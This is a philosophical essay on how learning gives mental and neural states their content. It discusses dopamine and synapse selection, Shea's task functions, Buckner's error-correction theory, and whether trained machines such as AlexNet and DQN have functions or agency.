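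The recordings show what dopamine neurons respond to, but not whether dopamine changes behaviour. Rats will press a lever to electrically stimulate the brain region that contains these neurons, but fewer than 60 per cent of the neurons there make dopamine, so the current might work through the others. Witten, Steinberg and colleagues (2011), in *Recombinase-Driver Rat Lines*, bred rats in which they could selectively make dopamine neurons sensitive to light. In one line, 99 per cent of the light-sensitive neurons in the target area were dopamine neurons. *Light Up the Brain*, a review of such methods, describes a test in which the rats could poke their noses into two identical ports, only one of which switched on the light in their brains. They came to strongly prefer that port, although it gave them no food or drink.

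A mouse study published around the same time found that stimulating dopamine neurons was not enough to teach this behaviour, but later work supported Witten and colleagues. Steinberg, Boivin and colleagues (2014), in *Positive Reinforcement Mediated by Midbrain Dopamine Neurons*, found that stimulating the ends of the dopamine neurons in the nucleus accumbens was enough, and that blocking either of two types of dopamine receptor there weakened the effect of stimulating the cells themselves. Garson and Papineau expect selection among the synapses that connect the prefrontal cortex to the nucleus accumbens.

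### Do these synapses compete?

This is good evidence that dopamine makes the behaviour that preceded it more frequent. Garson and Papineau need two further claims: that dopamine strengthens the particular synapses that produced the behaviour, and that it does so at the expense of others. Schultz and colleagues suggested, but only as a possibility, that dopamine influences choices by changing "the level of competition" in the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. Garson acknowledged in 2012 that the cellular mechanisms were not fully known, and that there would be no selection among synapses unless they interacted.

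The formula itself gives a reason to doubt that prediction error alone would make the red synapse drive out the blue one. In the model, a cue's weight changes only when that cue is active and there is an error. The rat in Garson and Papineau's example meets red things and blue things separately, so an increase in the red weight does not affect the blue one. If the rat expected nothing from blue things to begin with, eating one produces no error, and the blue synapse stays as it was instead of disappearing. Cues that occur together do compete, because they contribute to a single prediction. This is how the model explains blocking, the effect Kamin found, in which an animal learns nothing about a new cue if an old one already predicts the outcome. For the red synapse to drive out the blue one, the two must compete for something other than a shared prediction, as the synapses in the kittens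 seem to.

A burst of dopamine might make an animal more active by energising the movement under way, without causing any learning. *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations do not specify the vigor of ongoing actions*, published in 2025, reports experiments that used light to inhibit or stimulate dopamine neurons in mice for one or two seconds at the start of about 30 per cent of trials. The conclusion stated in its title counts against this possibility, and so makes it a little more likely that dopamine affects behaviour through learning. But the result does not show which synapses change, or whether one gains at another's expense.

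Garson and Papineau's argument doesn't depend entirely on dopamine. If the synapses don't compete, the rat's habits may still compete, since a rat that is eating one thing can't be eating another. That would give the habit a function. However, the representation is supposed to be in the brain, and it would be less clear which part of the brain had acquired a function by selection.

### What makes a population

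Kingsbury's example of rocks on a beach shows why Garson cares so much about interaction. Harder rocks last longer, but one rock's erosion makes no difference to how long another lasts. The rocks are therefore not a population, and on Garson's theory their hardness has no function.

Neander suggested a harder case to Garson, in which the rocks lie in a pile and the waves rub them together, so that hard rocks wear down soft ones. Garson answers with a measure called *linkage*, the number of pairs that affect each other's prospects divided by the number of possible pairs. If ten rocks form a pyramid with rows of four, three, two and one, and each rock affects only those it touches, 18 of the 45 possible pairs interact, so the linkage is 0.4. In a newborn rat, by contrast, several nerve fibres connect to each muscle fibre, and within two weeks only one remains. Each nerve fibre's success means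 failure for the rest, so the linkage is nearly perfect. Garson suggests that we could require a linkage above 0.5, or say that a group with low linkage is barely a population and its members barely have functions.

A reviewer pointed out that the brain scores lower than the rocks on this measure. Garson estimated a linkage of about 0.08 for one part of the hippocampus, which has 250,000 neurons that each contact perhaps 10,000 others. He replied that the relevant population is much smaller and includes only the synapses that compete for the same target. That is reasonable, but we can also choose a smaller group from the pile. The top rock and the two beneath it all touch one another, so their linkage is 1. The measure doesn't exclude the rocks unless there is a principled reason to count small groups of synapses but not small groups of rocks.

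Critics have similarly objected that the appeal to populations either doesn't achieve its purpose or is arbitrary. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), Garson revised his notion of a population and argued that his choice of this notion is not arbitrary.

Garson and Papineau have another way to exclude the rocks. Natural selection is often cumulative. The winners of one round compete in the next, which is how complex organs such as eyes evolve. The beach sorts the rocks only once, but neural selection can be cumulative. Garson and Papineau cite research on zebrafish, in which nerve fibres from the eye compete for places in a part of the brain called the tectum. A fibre that wins control of one neuron can send out new branches and connect to others, where it may have to compete again. One of the studies they cite, by Gosse and colleagues (2008), found that the fibres' map-like order in the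 tectum can arise without competition, so selection doesn't explain everything about the fish's wiring.

Garson and Papineau don't require selection to be cumulative, because that would rule out cases they want to keep. Dark wings spread among peppered moths when pollution blackened the trees, and many biologists would say the colour's function is camouflage, although the change was simple. The nerve fibres that win a place on a rat's muscle don't usually compete again either. Answering the objection about the rocks therefore still depends on finding a satisfactory definition of a population.

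### Can one synapse be about a berry?

The philosopher Rosa Cao argued in 2012 that single neurons and synapses are the wrong places to look for content. The receiving cell has access only to what happens at its own surface, so the signal it gets at a synapse could carry information only about the amount of some chemical in the gap. Cao also held that signals carry genuine meaning only if their receiver can use them to get rewards from its environment and has some flexibility in how it responds, and a single neuron has little capacity for either.

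Garson and Papineau reply that Cao has no good reason to assume that a signal is about its nearest cause. On a consumer-based theory, the signal's content depends on what the consumer needs to do its job. They take the consumer in their example to be the routine that makes the rat eat, and that routine does its job only if there is food nearby. So the synapse can be about the food even though the next cell in the chain has no access to food.

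This answers Cao's point about access, but only by choosing a different consumer. Cao asked what the signal means to the cell that receives it, whereas Garson and Papineau ask what it contributes to the rat's behaviour. If the content depends on a feeding routine that involves many cells, it may be more natural to say that the synapse is part of a larger system that represents food. Garson and Papineau could accept this with little change to their view, since they allow groups of synapses to have functions. But they can't easily give up the claim that selection acted on the same thing that has the content.

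### Learning without consequences

Pavlov's dog learned that a sound meant food, but the food came whatever the dog did. Garson and Papineau describe such learning as the strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together. The new connection represents that food will follow the sound, but their theory gives it no direct function because it didn't survive through any effect it had. They turn instead to Millikan's derived functions, and say that the connection gets its function from the evolved learning mechanism.

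Their description of classical conditioning is too simple, because blocking shows that joint activity is not always enough. The connection seems to depend on a prediction error as well. But this doesn't affect their main point, because an error in predicting food is not an effect of the dog's behaviour either.

Garson and Papineau's division between direct and derived functions looks less natural because the same dopamine signal may help an animal learn both that a light predicts juice and that touching a lever produces it. On their view, the first lesson would give the brain a derived function and the second a direct one, although the contents might be equally new. They consider it a virtue of their theory that it explains new contents by selection alone, but in classical conditioning the only selection involved is the evolution of the learning mechanism.

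### Addiction as a test case

If derived functions can account for Pavlov's dog, they can presumably account for the rat too. The rat evolved a mechanism for learning from reward, and the red synapse could derive its function from that mechanism. Competition among synapses would then be only how the mechanism works.

Garson and Papineau admit that the two accounts usually give a learned state the same function, and that perhaps the issue is not "worth fighting over". Garson had earlier given a practical reason for preferring direct functions, with the example of a brain area that responds to written words. Evolution can't have selected this area for reading. Its function might derive from a mechanism for recognising shapes, one for communicating or one for tracking regularities, and it is not obvious how anyone could find out which.

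But direct functions also require evidence. Elber-Dorozko warns in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* that many of the brain's abilities are side effects of what evolution or learning favoured, just as a light bulb's heat is a side effect of how it makes light. To show that the area has the direct function of recognising words, one would have to show that its connections survived because they helped it do so.

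Addiction is meant to distinguish the two accounts. Dopamine normally strengthens habits that have led to something biologically useful, such as food. Drugs such as alcohol, nicotine and cocaine raise dopamine without any such benefit, and so strengthen whatever the user did to get them. Garson and Papineau call this a "rogue" selection mechanism, an unintended by-product of the evolved one. They find it natural to say that the resulting habits, and the brain connections that support them, have the function of leading the user to the drug. The evolved mechanism's function is to produce habits that bring biological rewards, so the drug habits can't derive their function from it and must have it directly.

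The rats that stimulated their own dopamine neurons are perhaps an even clearer example, because a flash of light inside the skull replaced any natural reward. If the experimenter switches the light to the other port overnight, a rat that returns to the old one in the morning seems to have made a mistake. Similarly, a smoker may go out of habit to a shop that has stopped selling cigarettes. Something in the smoker's brain plausibly represents cigarettes as available there, and this became wrong only when the shop stopped selling them, which fits a function of getting cigarettes. If the function were to lead the smoker to something good for the body, as the evolved mechanism requires, the state would have been just as wrong when the shop still sold them.

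This is a good argument, but it doesn't prove that the function is direct. An evolved mechanism can have a function at each stage. This one helps animals survive by getting them food, and it gets them food by strengthening whatever leads to a release of dopamine. A defender of Millikan could say that the smoker's habit has the function of releasing dopamine, derived from the strengthening stage, and performs it when the shop has cigarettes. The habit fails only at the further function of doing the smoker some good. Garson and Papineau would answer that releasing dopamine is merely the procedure by which the mechanism selects useful habits. But a procedure that evolution favoured for its results can surely have a function too.

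The case is also weaker at the level of the brain than at the level of behaviour. Garson notes that addicts lose pleasure in other things and that drug-seeking increases at the expense of their other activities, so there is something like competition between the behaviours. He calls the selection of synapses in addiction only a "plausible candidate". He also thinks the function of a drug habit may differ from person to person. It always includes the release of dopamine, but one person's habit may also have persisted because it relieved boredom, and another's because it made joining a group easier. These differences could matter for treatment, whether or not the functions are direct.

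A decisive case would need a learning mechanism that had no evolved function at any stage. Swampman has such a mechanism if he can learn from rewards, but people who disagree about functions already disagree about his case.

### Concepts that survive by consistency

The rat's synapse represents something here and now. It's harder to see how selection by reward could produce a concept of traffic lights, which people can use to think about traffic lights they have never seen and don't want anything from. Garson and Papineau turn to a proposal in a 2017 book by Millikan. She thinks each person has their own mental term for a thing or kind, called a *unicept*, and a mechanism for recognising that thing or kind when it turns up again, called a *unitracker*. The term refers to whatever its unitracker has the function of tracking.

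Some unitrackers may be innate, but a person has to develop new ones for new things, partly by trial and error. Millikan suggests that the test of a unitracker is consistency. A good one lets its owner confirm the same judgements on different occasions without producing contradictory ones. The brain keeps unitrackers that pass this test and changes or discards those that fail.

Garson and Papineau give the example of a man whose unitracker responds to both candyfloss and fibreglass insulation, which look similar. He eats some candyfloss and concludes that this stuff is sweet. Later he tries some fibreglass and concludes that it isn't. Since he takes them to be the same stuff, he has contradicted himself, and he either gives up the unitracker or splits it in two. Nobody has rewarded him for having the right concept, and a contradiction can prompt this change even if he has no use for either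 substance.

This avoids Kingsbury's complaint that many beliefs and concepts bring no reward that could reinforce them. But it is doubtful that this counts as selection by Garson's own standard. The man's unitracker fails because two of its own judgements conflict, not because a rival did better, so there may be no population to select from. The test also works only if he makes the right comparison. If he never tastes the fibreglass, he may keep the same unitracker for life without any contradiction, and its history will not determine whether his concept is of candyfloss alone or of both candyfloss and fibreglass.

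## Task functions and a forward-looking rival, 2013–2022

Garson and Papineau could say that learning gives a synapse its own function only if synapses compete. Shea's 2018 theory avoids this problem by assigning functions to what a whole animal achieves. Learning is one of several processes that can turn an achievement into a function, so on his theory content still depends on the past. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Houston, proposed in 2022 that content depends instead on how an animal's learning would correct its mistakes in the future.

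### Reliable outcomes

Suppose you reach for a button, and an experimenter secretly moves it while your eyes are jumping to a new point. Your hand changes course and touches the button anyway. If you put on goggles that shift everything you see by 15 degrees, you miss the button at first, but after some practice you hit it again.

Shea calls an outcome like touching the button a *robust outcome*. A system produces it in response to a range of different inputs, and succeeds in a range of circumstances that could have affected its success. The definition leaves out goals because a goal already has content, but it requires some sensitivity to the surroundings. A ball that constantly shakes itself will reach the bottom of a crater from many starting points, but it would shake in the same way anywhere, so reaching the bottom isn't a robust outcome. A flower's closing in the evening isn't robust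 either if only a fall in temperature makes it close. If fading light could also make it close, the outcome would be robust, and Shea accepts that something inside the flower might then represent the time of day.

### Three ways to stabilize an outcome

Because Swampman would produce many outcomes robustly from the start, Shea requires more than robustness for an outcome to count as a success. Producing the outcome in the past must also help to explain why the system produces it now. For example, the mountain chickadee, a small bird, hides food and comes back for it. She finds it today partly because finding food helped her ancestors to reproduce (natural selection). The food she found last week also kept her alive (survival) and rewarded whatever she had done to find it (learning with feedback). Shea calls an outcome *stabilized* if at least one of these three processes has favoured it.

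Selection and learning make one outcome more likely than the alternatives. Survival is less selective, because staying alive preserves everything the chickadee tends to do.

Learning can stabilise an outcome by itself. A child claps, a parent smiles, and the child learns to clap at suitable moments. Making the parent smile is now a function of the child's clapping, and we can say so without knowing why evolution made smiles rewarding. Shea agrees with Millikan that learned states can also derive functions from evolved mechanisms, but thinks these functions are often too unspecific. A mechanism for recognising people by their faces can give a baby's new state the function of tracking one particular person. Classical conditioning is much more general, and Shea describes its function only as tracking something useful that goes with a pattern in the input. The new state in Pavlov's dog would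 therefore have a very indeterminate function until the new association guided behaviour with useful results.

In full, an outcome F is a *task function* of a system S if and only if:

1. S produces F in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of different relevant circumstances.
2. At least one of the following is true:
   - producing F has systematically contributed to the evolutionary success of systems like S that produce it
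   - producing F has systematically contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce it
   - S is an organism, and producing F has systematically contributed to its survival
   - somebody designed S to produce F.

Shea includes design because designed systems behave in similar ways. But design can't explain where content originally comes from, because designers' intentions already have content.

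Shea lists particular processes instead of using a single formula such as Larry Wright's, which would be neater but covers too much. A leaking gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everybody who comes to mend it, but nobody thinks that poisoning people is the hose's function. Shea's list includes only processes that, in nature, tend to occur together with robust outcomes. They do so because learning, for instance, gives an animal new ways round obstacles, and staying alive lets it keep trying.

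### From function to content

A task function is something a system achieves, and content comes from how the system achieves it. Dretske required a state inside an animal to correlate perfectly with a condition in the world. For Shea, the state need only make the condition more or less probable than it would otherwise be, but the correlation must hold for the same reason throughout the region where the animal uses it. Otherwise, an animal that learned from some cases would be right about new ones only by luck.

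This helps with a bird that meets some red beads while it is learning to eat red pellets. When the bird is in this state, a pellet is more likely to be there, though not certain, and that is enough to explain how the bird gets fed.

Most of a state's correlations still don't give it content. A state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition explains, without help from any further correlation, how the system's inner workings achieve its task functions. The firing in a frog's visual system correlates with small, dark things, but this explains how frogs get fed only if we add that small, dark things are often nutritious. The firing's correlation with nutritious flying things explains this directly, so the firing represents nutritious flying things.

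Content can also come from a structural match, like the one between a map and a landscape. Shea thinks a rat has such a map in its hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. The match provides content only if it helps explain how the rat gets where it is going.

### A device that finds its charger

Shea's own illustration is a simple device that moves along a line and stops at a power source. It has four working parts:

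| Part | How it works | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | A detector sets it according to where the device is | The device's position |
| *t* | It changes at random until a recharge fixes it | The position of the power source |
| δ | It equals *t* − *r* | The distance to the power source |
| *a* | It depends on δ and drives the wheels | The device's velocity |

Suppose the power source is at position 10 and the device is at 4. If *t* is 10 and *r* is 4, δ is 6 and the device moves forward. When it reaches 10, δ is 0 and it stops. If somebody pushes it to 13, δ becomes −3 and it moves back.

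Now suppose interference makes *r* read 3 too high. At position 4, *r* is 7 and δ is only 3. The device sets off but stops at position 7, where *r* reads 10. It fails to reach the power source because *r* misrepresents the device's position.

The part *t* shows what learning contributes. If *t* happens to be 6 before the first recharge, the device will reliably go to 6 and stop there. This isn't yet a mistake, because nothing has favoured one stopping place over another. Eventually the device comes across the power source by chance, and the recharge fixes *t* at 10. If a fault later changes *t* back to 6, the device will behave as it did before the recharge, but now it will be making an error.

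Shea also considers a version in which *t* is correct from the start and recharging only keeps the device running. But read literally, the definition counts survival only for organisms, so the version that learns is the safer example.

"Power source" and "place worth reaching" explain this device's success equally well, and Shea accepts that nothing determines which is the right content. But his theory does rule out many other contents. If a lamp at one end of the bench made the light fade steadily along the line, *t* would also correlate with the brightness at the power source. That correlation explains the device's success only if we add that brightness varies with position.

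### What this implies about learned content

On Shea's theory, learned and evolved content don't differ in kind in the way Dretske thought, because correlations can explain how an outcome became stable whichever process stabilized it, and Dretske's bird is one case among many. Learning also doesn't have to recruit a state that already indicates something. The correlation may develop during learning, as it does when engineers train an artificial neural network.

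Shea's theory also explains why people usually acquire a concept from the things it is about, such as the concept of a doorknob from doorknobs. This puzzled Fodor, because if content depends only on what a state responds to now, a lucky knock on the head could have produced the concept just as well. On Shea's theory we should expect this, because the objects an animal deals with while it learns are usually the ones that explain why its new behaviour works. However, the theory is about simpler states than the concept of a doorknob, and leaves open whether beliefs and desires get their content in the same way.

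### Signals about predictions

The dopamine signals that drive learning may have content too. Shea argued in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) that they represent something about another representation, the animal's expectation of reward. The same juice produces an error signal in a monkey that didn't expect it but not in one that did, so the signal can't just be about the juice. Under Shea's test, a signal is about another representation if its correctness depends on that representation's content. The dopamine signal passes if it is correct only when the monkey's expectation was wrong by the amount signalled.

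One could object that the brain is just comparing two levels of activity, and that this would work even if neither level were about anything. Shea's later theory suggests a reply. Adjusting the expectation helps the monkey get more reward because the expectation is an estimate of reward, so an explanation of the monkey's success has to mention what the expectation is about.

Millikan's theory leads to a similar view of a wider family of signals. Pain and Mann's *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (2024) applies the theory to models in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. It concludes that an error signal represents the discrepancy between a prediction and the state of affairs predicted.

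If Shea is right, one part of a learner's brain can represent that another part was wrong. But the first part represents only that the reward was larger or smaller than expected. If a pigeon pecks a red, round key and gets no grain, the error signal doesn't show whether the bird was wrong about the colour, the shape or the grain.

Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that reinforcement learning involves representations quite unlike the ones philosophers usually discuss. A learning program estimates the *value* of each state, the total reward it can expect from there on. It may also have a *forward model*, which predicts what would follow from an action. Unlike the firing in a frog's eye, which a fly triggers, these representations don't need a trigger in the outside world. Rusanen and colleagues say that the success of these representations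 depends on how much reward they help to bring, not on whether they describe the world correctly. They also say that a reward is not an object, since sugar usually rewards a capuchin monkey but not a cat, and is more rewarding to a hungry animal. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether a reward signal is about sugar or about grapefruit.

This is a useful warning against assuming that everything an animal learns from reward is about objects in front of it, since some of it may be about the animal's own prospects. But the contrast with describing the world correctly seems too sharp. If a program estimates a total reward of 10 from a state that brings 2 on average, the estimate is inaccurate, and learning will tend to correct it. Rusanen and colleagues also accept that a robot hand can pick up a leaf only if the program's simplified environment corresponds well enough to the real one, including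 the leaf's size and position. On Shea's theory, that correspondence could give the program's states content about the leaf, because it explains how the hand succeeds.

### What learning would correct

Buckner builds a theory of content on learning from failed predictions. It draws partly on a network that Gluck and Myers proposed as an account of the hippocampus. The network receives information from the senses, predicts what it will receive next, and adjusts its connections to reduce the error in its predictions. Because it has fewer units in the middle than at either end, it can't store every pattern, so it has to group together patterns that predict the same things and separate those that predict different things. Over time, the groups tend to settle on features that actually occur together, such as those of a natural kind.

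Suppose an animal takes a plastic decoy for a duck. It expects quacking and feathers from past experience, but finds neither. The failed prediction leads it to change how it recognises ducks, perhaps by giving more weight to quacking. If the change makes its predictions worse, further errors will tend to undo it.

On Buckner's theory, a representation's content is whatever it would probably come to indicate better if properly functioning learning of this kind changed it in the animal's present environment. The animal misrepresented the decoy because its learning was leading the representation to indicate ducks and not decoys. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she said "Look at the big kitty!" Buckner thinks she already had a representation of cats, because she would predictably learn to avoid this mistake.

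Unlike Dretske's early theory, Buckner's doesn't need a teacher to rule out contents such as "bird or aeroplane", because the animal can check its own predictions. The theory also doesn't need the future to affect the present, because the animal compares what it expects now with what it perceives now and doesn't need to know where its learning will end.

Buckner thinks there are three different kinds of content, not simply one from evolution and one from learning. Natural selection can produce the first kind, and simple learning from reward can produce the second. The third belongs only to animals that can discover and correct their own errors. A frog that would never stop snapping at pellets has none of the third kind, though its states may still have content of the first.

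### Ravens and peepholes

Buckner thinks this approach can help with disputes about animals. When ravens hide food, they take more care if another raven is watching. They might understand that the other bird can see them, or they might just respond to the direction of its gaze. In 2016, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner trained ravens to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, so that they could steal it later. The ravens then hid food themselves beside a covered window with an open peephole. They could see no other bird, but a loudspeaker in the next room played the sounds of one. The ravens behaved as they did when another raven was watching through the open window, not as they did when both the window and the peephole were closed.

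The ravens had no gaze to respond to, so the experiment is good evidence that they had learned something more general, though some sceptics remain unconvinced. Buckner takes the result to show that the ravens' representations were about seeing even before they knew about peepholes, because their learning could lead them there. But a backward-looking theory could support the same conclusion, since guarding food had helped the ravens when a rival would otherwise have seen where the food was, whatever cue they used. The experiment therefore supports a claim about ravens more than it supports Buckner's theory over its rivals.

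### Half-trained animals and animals that have stopped learning

The two theories often agree about an animal in the middle of learning. Suppose Dretske's bird has eaten enough red pellets for reward to strengthen its pecking, but still pecks at red beads just as readily. Shea and Buckner can both call a peck at a bead an error. For Shea, it is an error because the correlation between the bird's internal state and food explains why the pecking has become established. For Buckner, it is an error because more experience would teach the bird to stop pecking at beads.

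Shea and Buckner disagree if the beads look so much like pellets that the bird could never learn to tell them apart. The bird's past success still came from pellets, so on Shea's theory it is wrong about every bead. Buckner doesn't assign contents finer than the discriminations an animal could learn to make. On his view, the bird's state would be about something like small red things, and the bird would be right about the beads.

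The present environment also matters more on Buckner's definition than on Shea's theory. If somebody moved the half-trained bird to an aviary where the red beads contain food and the red pellets are plastic, learning would now lead it towards the beads. Buckner's definition therefore seems to give the bird's state a new content before it has pecked at anything. On Shea's theory, the state keeps its old content until the bird's behaviour has had new results.

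Animals that can no longer learn are a harder case for Buckner's theory. Some people with damage to the cerebellum can still correct a reaching movement midway, but they don't adapt to goggles that shift their view. On Shea's theory, touching the target is still the right outcome because of their earlier history, so their misses count as errors however long they wear the goggles. Buckner's theory is about whole animals and doesn't apply directly to the control of a hand, but the same question arises for concepts. If an injury prevented someone from ever revising their concept of a duck, it would be odd to say that they had stopped thinking about ducks, or that a decoy could no longer fool them.

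Buckner could reply that the definition mentions properly functioning learning, and that this person's learning isn't. But then we need to know what the learning is supposed to do. If its evolution or the person's earlier life determines that, the theory depends on the past after all. If Buckner doesn't appeal to the past, the injury seems to remove the content.

### The trouble with possible futures

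Buckner's theory also has to specify what evidence the animal would get. A bird that has learned to avoid wasps may also avoid the harmless hoverflies that look like them, so it may never find out that hoverflies don't sting. Given the experiences it is likely to have, the bird won't learn to tell the two apart, but it probably would if somebody made it try both. Shea makes a similar complaint about theories that base function on future benefits, since they also have to specify which circumstances count.

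Shea also objects that a future benefit can't explain why an animal does something now. Buckner answers that content should help us predict how the animal will respond when it discovers a mistake, as well as what it does today. This is a reasonable role for content, but it leaves content with little causal role. The absence of quacking changes the animal's representation, and the fact that its learning was heading towards ducks doesn't seem to be a further cause of that change.

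### Is a list good enough?

Some critics of Shea think that his theory picks out a single content only by relying on what researchers find useful to explain. Shea replies that it relies on causal explanation, and that facts about what causally explains what don't depend on anybody's interests. If they do, every science faces the same difficulty. John Krakauer objects that we shouldn't posit representations where explanations of behaviour don't seem to need them. The flower is an awkward example, since it is hard to believe that a second cue for the evening could take it from representing nothing to representing the time of day. Shea (2022) replies that robustness comes in degrees, and that talk of representation explains less in simple cases.

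Shea's list of stabilizing processes isn't arbitrary, although survival looks like the odd one out because it doesn't favour any particular outcome. Robust behaviour, survival, learning and selection occur together so often in living things that a biologist can reasonably treat the cluster as a real category, even if no single formula captures it. Shea therefore has a reason to include survival that doesn't depend on wanting to give Swampman some content.

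Shea's list does give less guidance about new candidates. The learning in Buckner's decoy example is one such candidate. The animal improves its representation of ducks because a prediction failed, and it may do so without any reward or effect on its survival. Shea's clause about learning covers behaviour that persists because of its results, but the animal may have done nothing except look. Shea could say that the new state has a function derived from an evolved mechanism, but he thinks such functions are often very unspecific. He could add prediction to the list, but he would then have to say what counts as success in prediction when no behaviour depends on it.

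## Machines: the designer's intentions or the training history, 1987–2026

The needle of a fuel gauge represents the petrol level because an engineer meant it to. Many philosophers have thought the same about computers. John Searle argued that human thoughts have their content intrinsically, whereas a computer's states have only *derived* content, which comes from the people who program it. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, discusses sceptics who raise a similar doubt about robots. They argue that a Mars rover's design completely determines what the rover is for, so its actions are merely an extension of the roboticists' own.

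If the sceptics are right, learning makes no difference to what a machine's states are about. But machines can end up doing jobs their designers never thought of, and engineers who train a network often don't know what its parts do.

### A coin detector in Panama

*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett 1988, first published in 1987) describes a device in an American drinks machine that recognises US quarters. A quarter puts the device into a state, Q, and the device accepts the coin. Occasionally a worthless metal slug also puts it into Q, and we say that the device has made a mistake, although it reacts to the slug exactly as it does to a quarter. Dennett held that it is a quarter detector, rather than a "quarter or slug" detector, only because of what its designers, owners and users want from it.

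Now suppose somebody installs the device in Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and composition as a US quarter. Nothing inside the device has changed, but Q is now correct when the coin is a quarter-balboa and mistaken when it is a US quarter.

Dennett thought human thoughts get their content in the same way, except that natural selection takes the place of the designer. If the purposes behind a state fit several contents equally well, no further fact settles which is right. Dennett imagined a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes, which is always methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call that glug too. He thought there may be no fact about whether they have made a mistake.

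Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, objects that this analogy works only if selection explains our minds the way a programmer's design explains a program. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober had argued that it doesn't, because selection only eliminates. If a useful trait arises in an animal by mutation and her daughter inherits it, mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has it, whether or not an uncle without it died young. Neander replied that selection can help explain an individual's traits when its effects accumulate over many generations. Nanay doesn't settle the dispute but points out that Dennett has to take a side in it. Dretske had relied on Sober's view when he denied that evolution explains why an individual frog snaps at flies.

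The move to Panama also has no close parallel in animals. The detector's content changes at once because its new owners have new purposes for it. A frog moved to a laboratory full of plastic pellets has no new owner whose purposes could change what the firing of its neurons means.

### Dretske on borrowed intelligence

Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, concluded that machines can't be genuinely intelligent. An earlier example of his helps to explain why. Your friend connects a thermostat to the motor of a garage door so that the door opens on warm days. What the thermostat indicates helps to explain the door's behaviour, but only because your friend understood it and made the connection. Any intelligence behind the door's opening is your friend's. The same would be true of a robot whose engineers had installed all the right connections, however cleverly it behaved.

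Butlin reports that Dretske thought nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske's 1988 book had mentioned learning in artificial networks. Dretske's argument seems to prove less than he thought. It counts against connections that somebody installs, but a robot could form its connections through reward, as the bird that learned to eat red pellets did. The engineers' understanding would then not explain those connections.

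*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply published with Dretske's paper, distinguishes between a machine acquiring a new state and an existing state coming to represent something. Engineers could install states that don't yet represent anything but are "destined" to do so once the machine starts dealing with the world. For example, they might connect a robot's obstacle detector weakly to its brakes, knowing that a few collisions will strengthen the connection. Dretske could accept this, since the robot still has to learn. But if the engineers can predict exactly what it will learn, it is hard to see why those few collisions should matter so much.

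### Copied tools and trained networks

Millikan's theory gives artifacts functions in two ways. A new tool has a derived function, which comes from its maker's intention. A screwdriver also has a direct function, because people have kept copying screwdrivers that turned screws well. In 1998 the philosopher Beth Preston argued for giving intentions a smaller role. On her account, an untried prototype doesn't yet have a proper function, however clear its inventor's plans are. It gets one when people reproduce it because of what it does. This account suits pipe cleaners, which their inventor meant for smokers. Manufacturers now also make them for children's crafts, which the inventor's intention can't explain.

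This approach implies that the first coin detector to arrive in Panama has a new use but not yet a new function. If Panamanian firms keep ordering that model because it accepts balboas, accepting balboas becomes a function of the later machines.

Training produces functions that are harder to trace to anyone's intentions. Engineers choose a network's general structure, its training data and the feedback it gets, but usually not what each part will respond to. One could follow Millikan and say that the engineers gave the training procedure the general function of producing whatever does the task, and that the parts derive their functions from it. Or one could follow Papineau and say that training selects the parts for their effects and so gives them functions directly. The two accounts agree as long as training favours what the engineers wanted.

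### An image classifier and a game player

Butlin takes the second approach and treats learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right. He adds that in all real cases the learning process also has a function, which comes from natural selection or a designer. His main question, though, is which trained systems are agents with goals, since something can have a function without having a goal, as a heart does.

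Butlin argues that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets Dretske's conditions for action because it learned to produce certain outputs in certain internal states, and learned this partly because of what those states correlated with. Its engineers used supervised learning to train it to assign each image a probability for each of 1,000 categories. For example, a pattern of activity that correlated with pictures of pandas would come to produce the output "panda", because training tended to preserve connections that had this effect.

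AlexNet therefore resembles the bird that learned to eat red pellets, and by Dretske's standard it acts on its thoughts. Butlin finds this hard to believe, since AlexNet seems to classify images much as a heart pumps blood, without pursuing anything. So he thinks Dretske's conditions leave something out, and he looks for it in how AlexNet learned.

AlexNet's feedback was the right answer for the image it had just seen, and its own answer had no effect on which image came next. A reinforcement learner gets only a reward, and its outputs help determine what situation it faces next. To do well, it has to learn to reach situations from which it can get more reward. Butlin's example is DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. Its inputs were the pixels on the screen, its outputs were the moves a human player could make, and its reward was the change in the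 score.

DQN estimates a value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts its estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + γ · *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the reward and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. This is nearly the formula that Schultz and colleagues used for dopamine neurons, with the same discount γ for later rewards, but it gives values to actions.

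Consider a simple game in which the player starts at the foot of a ladder. Shooting brings 1 point and ends the game. Climbing the ladder brings nothing, but at the top the player can grab a key worth 10 points, which also ends the game. Suppose that all the estimates start at 0, that γ is 0.9, and that each update moves an estimate half of the way towards its target. The first time the system climbs and then grabs the key, the results are:

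- Climbing produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its value stays at 0.
- Grabbing the key produces an error of 10 − 0 = 10, so its value rises to 5.

The second time, climbing leads to a situation to which the system has already assigned a value of 5. The error is now 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the value of climbing rises to 2.25. That is more than shooting could ever be worth, so the system now ranks climbing above shooting at the foot of the ladder. With more practice, the value of grabbing the key approaches 10 and the value of climbing approaches 9, although climbing earns no points itself and gets its value from the key.

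Butlin calls such behaviour *instrumental*. On his account, something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to how outputs contribute to later reward. A robot programmed to follow the best route through a maze behaves instrumentally but hasn't learned to. AlexNet has learned, but nothing in its training could favour an output for its later effects. Language models trained only to predict the next word aren't agents either, because during that training their outputs don't affect their later inputs. Butlin notes that developers also train some language models by reinforcement learning.

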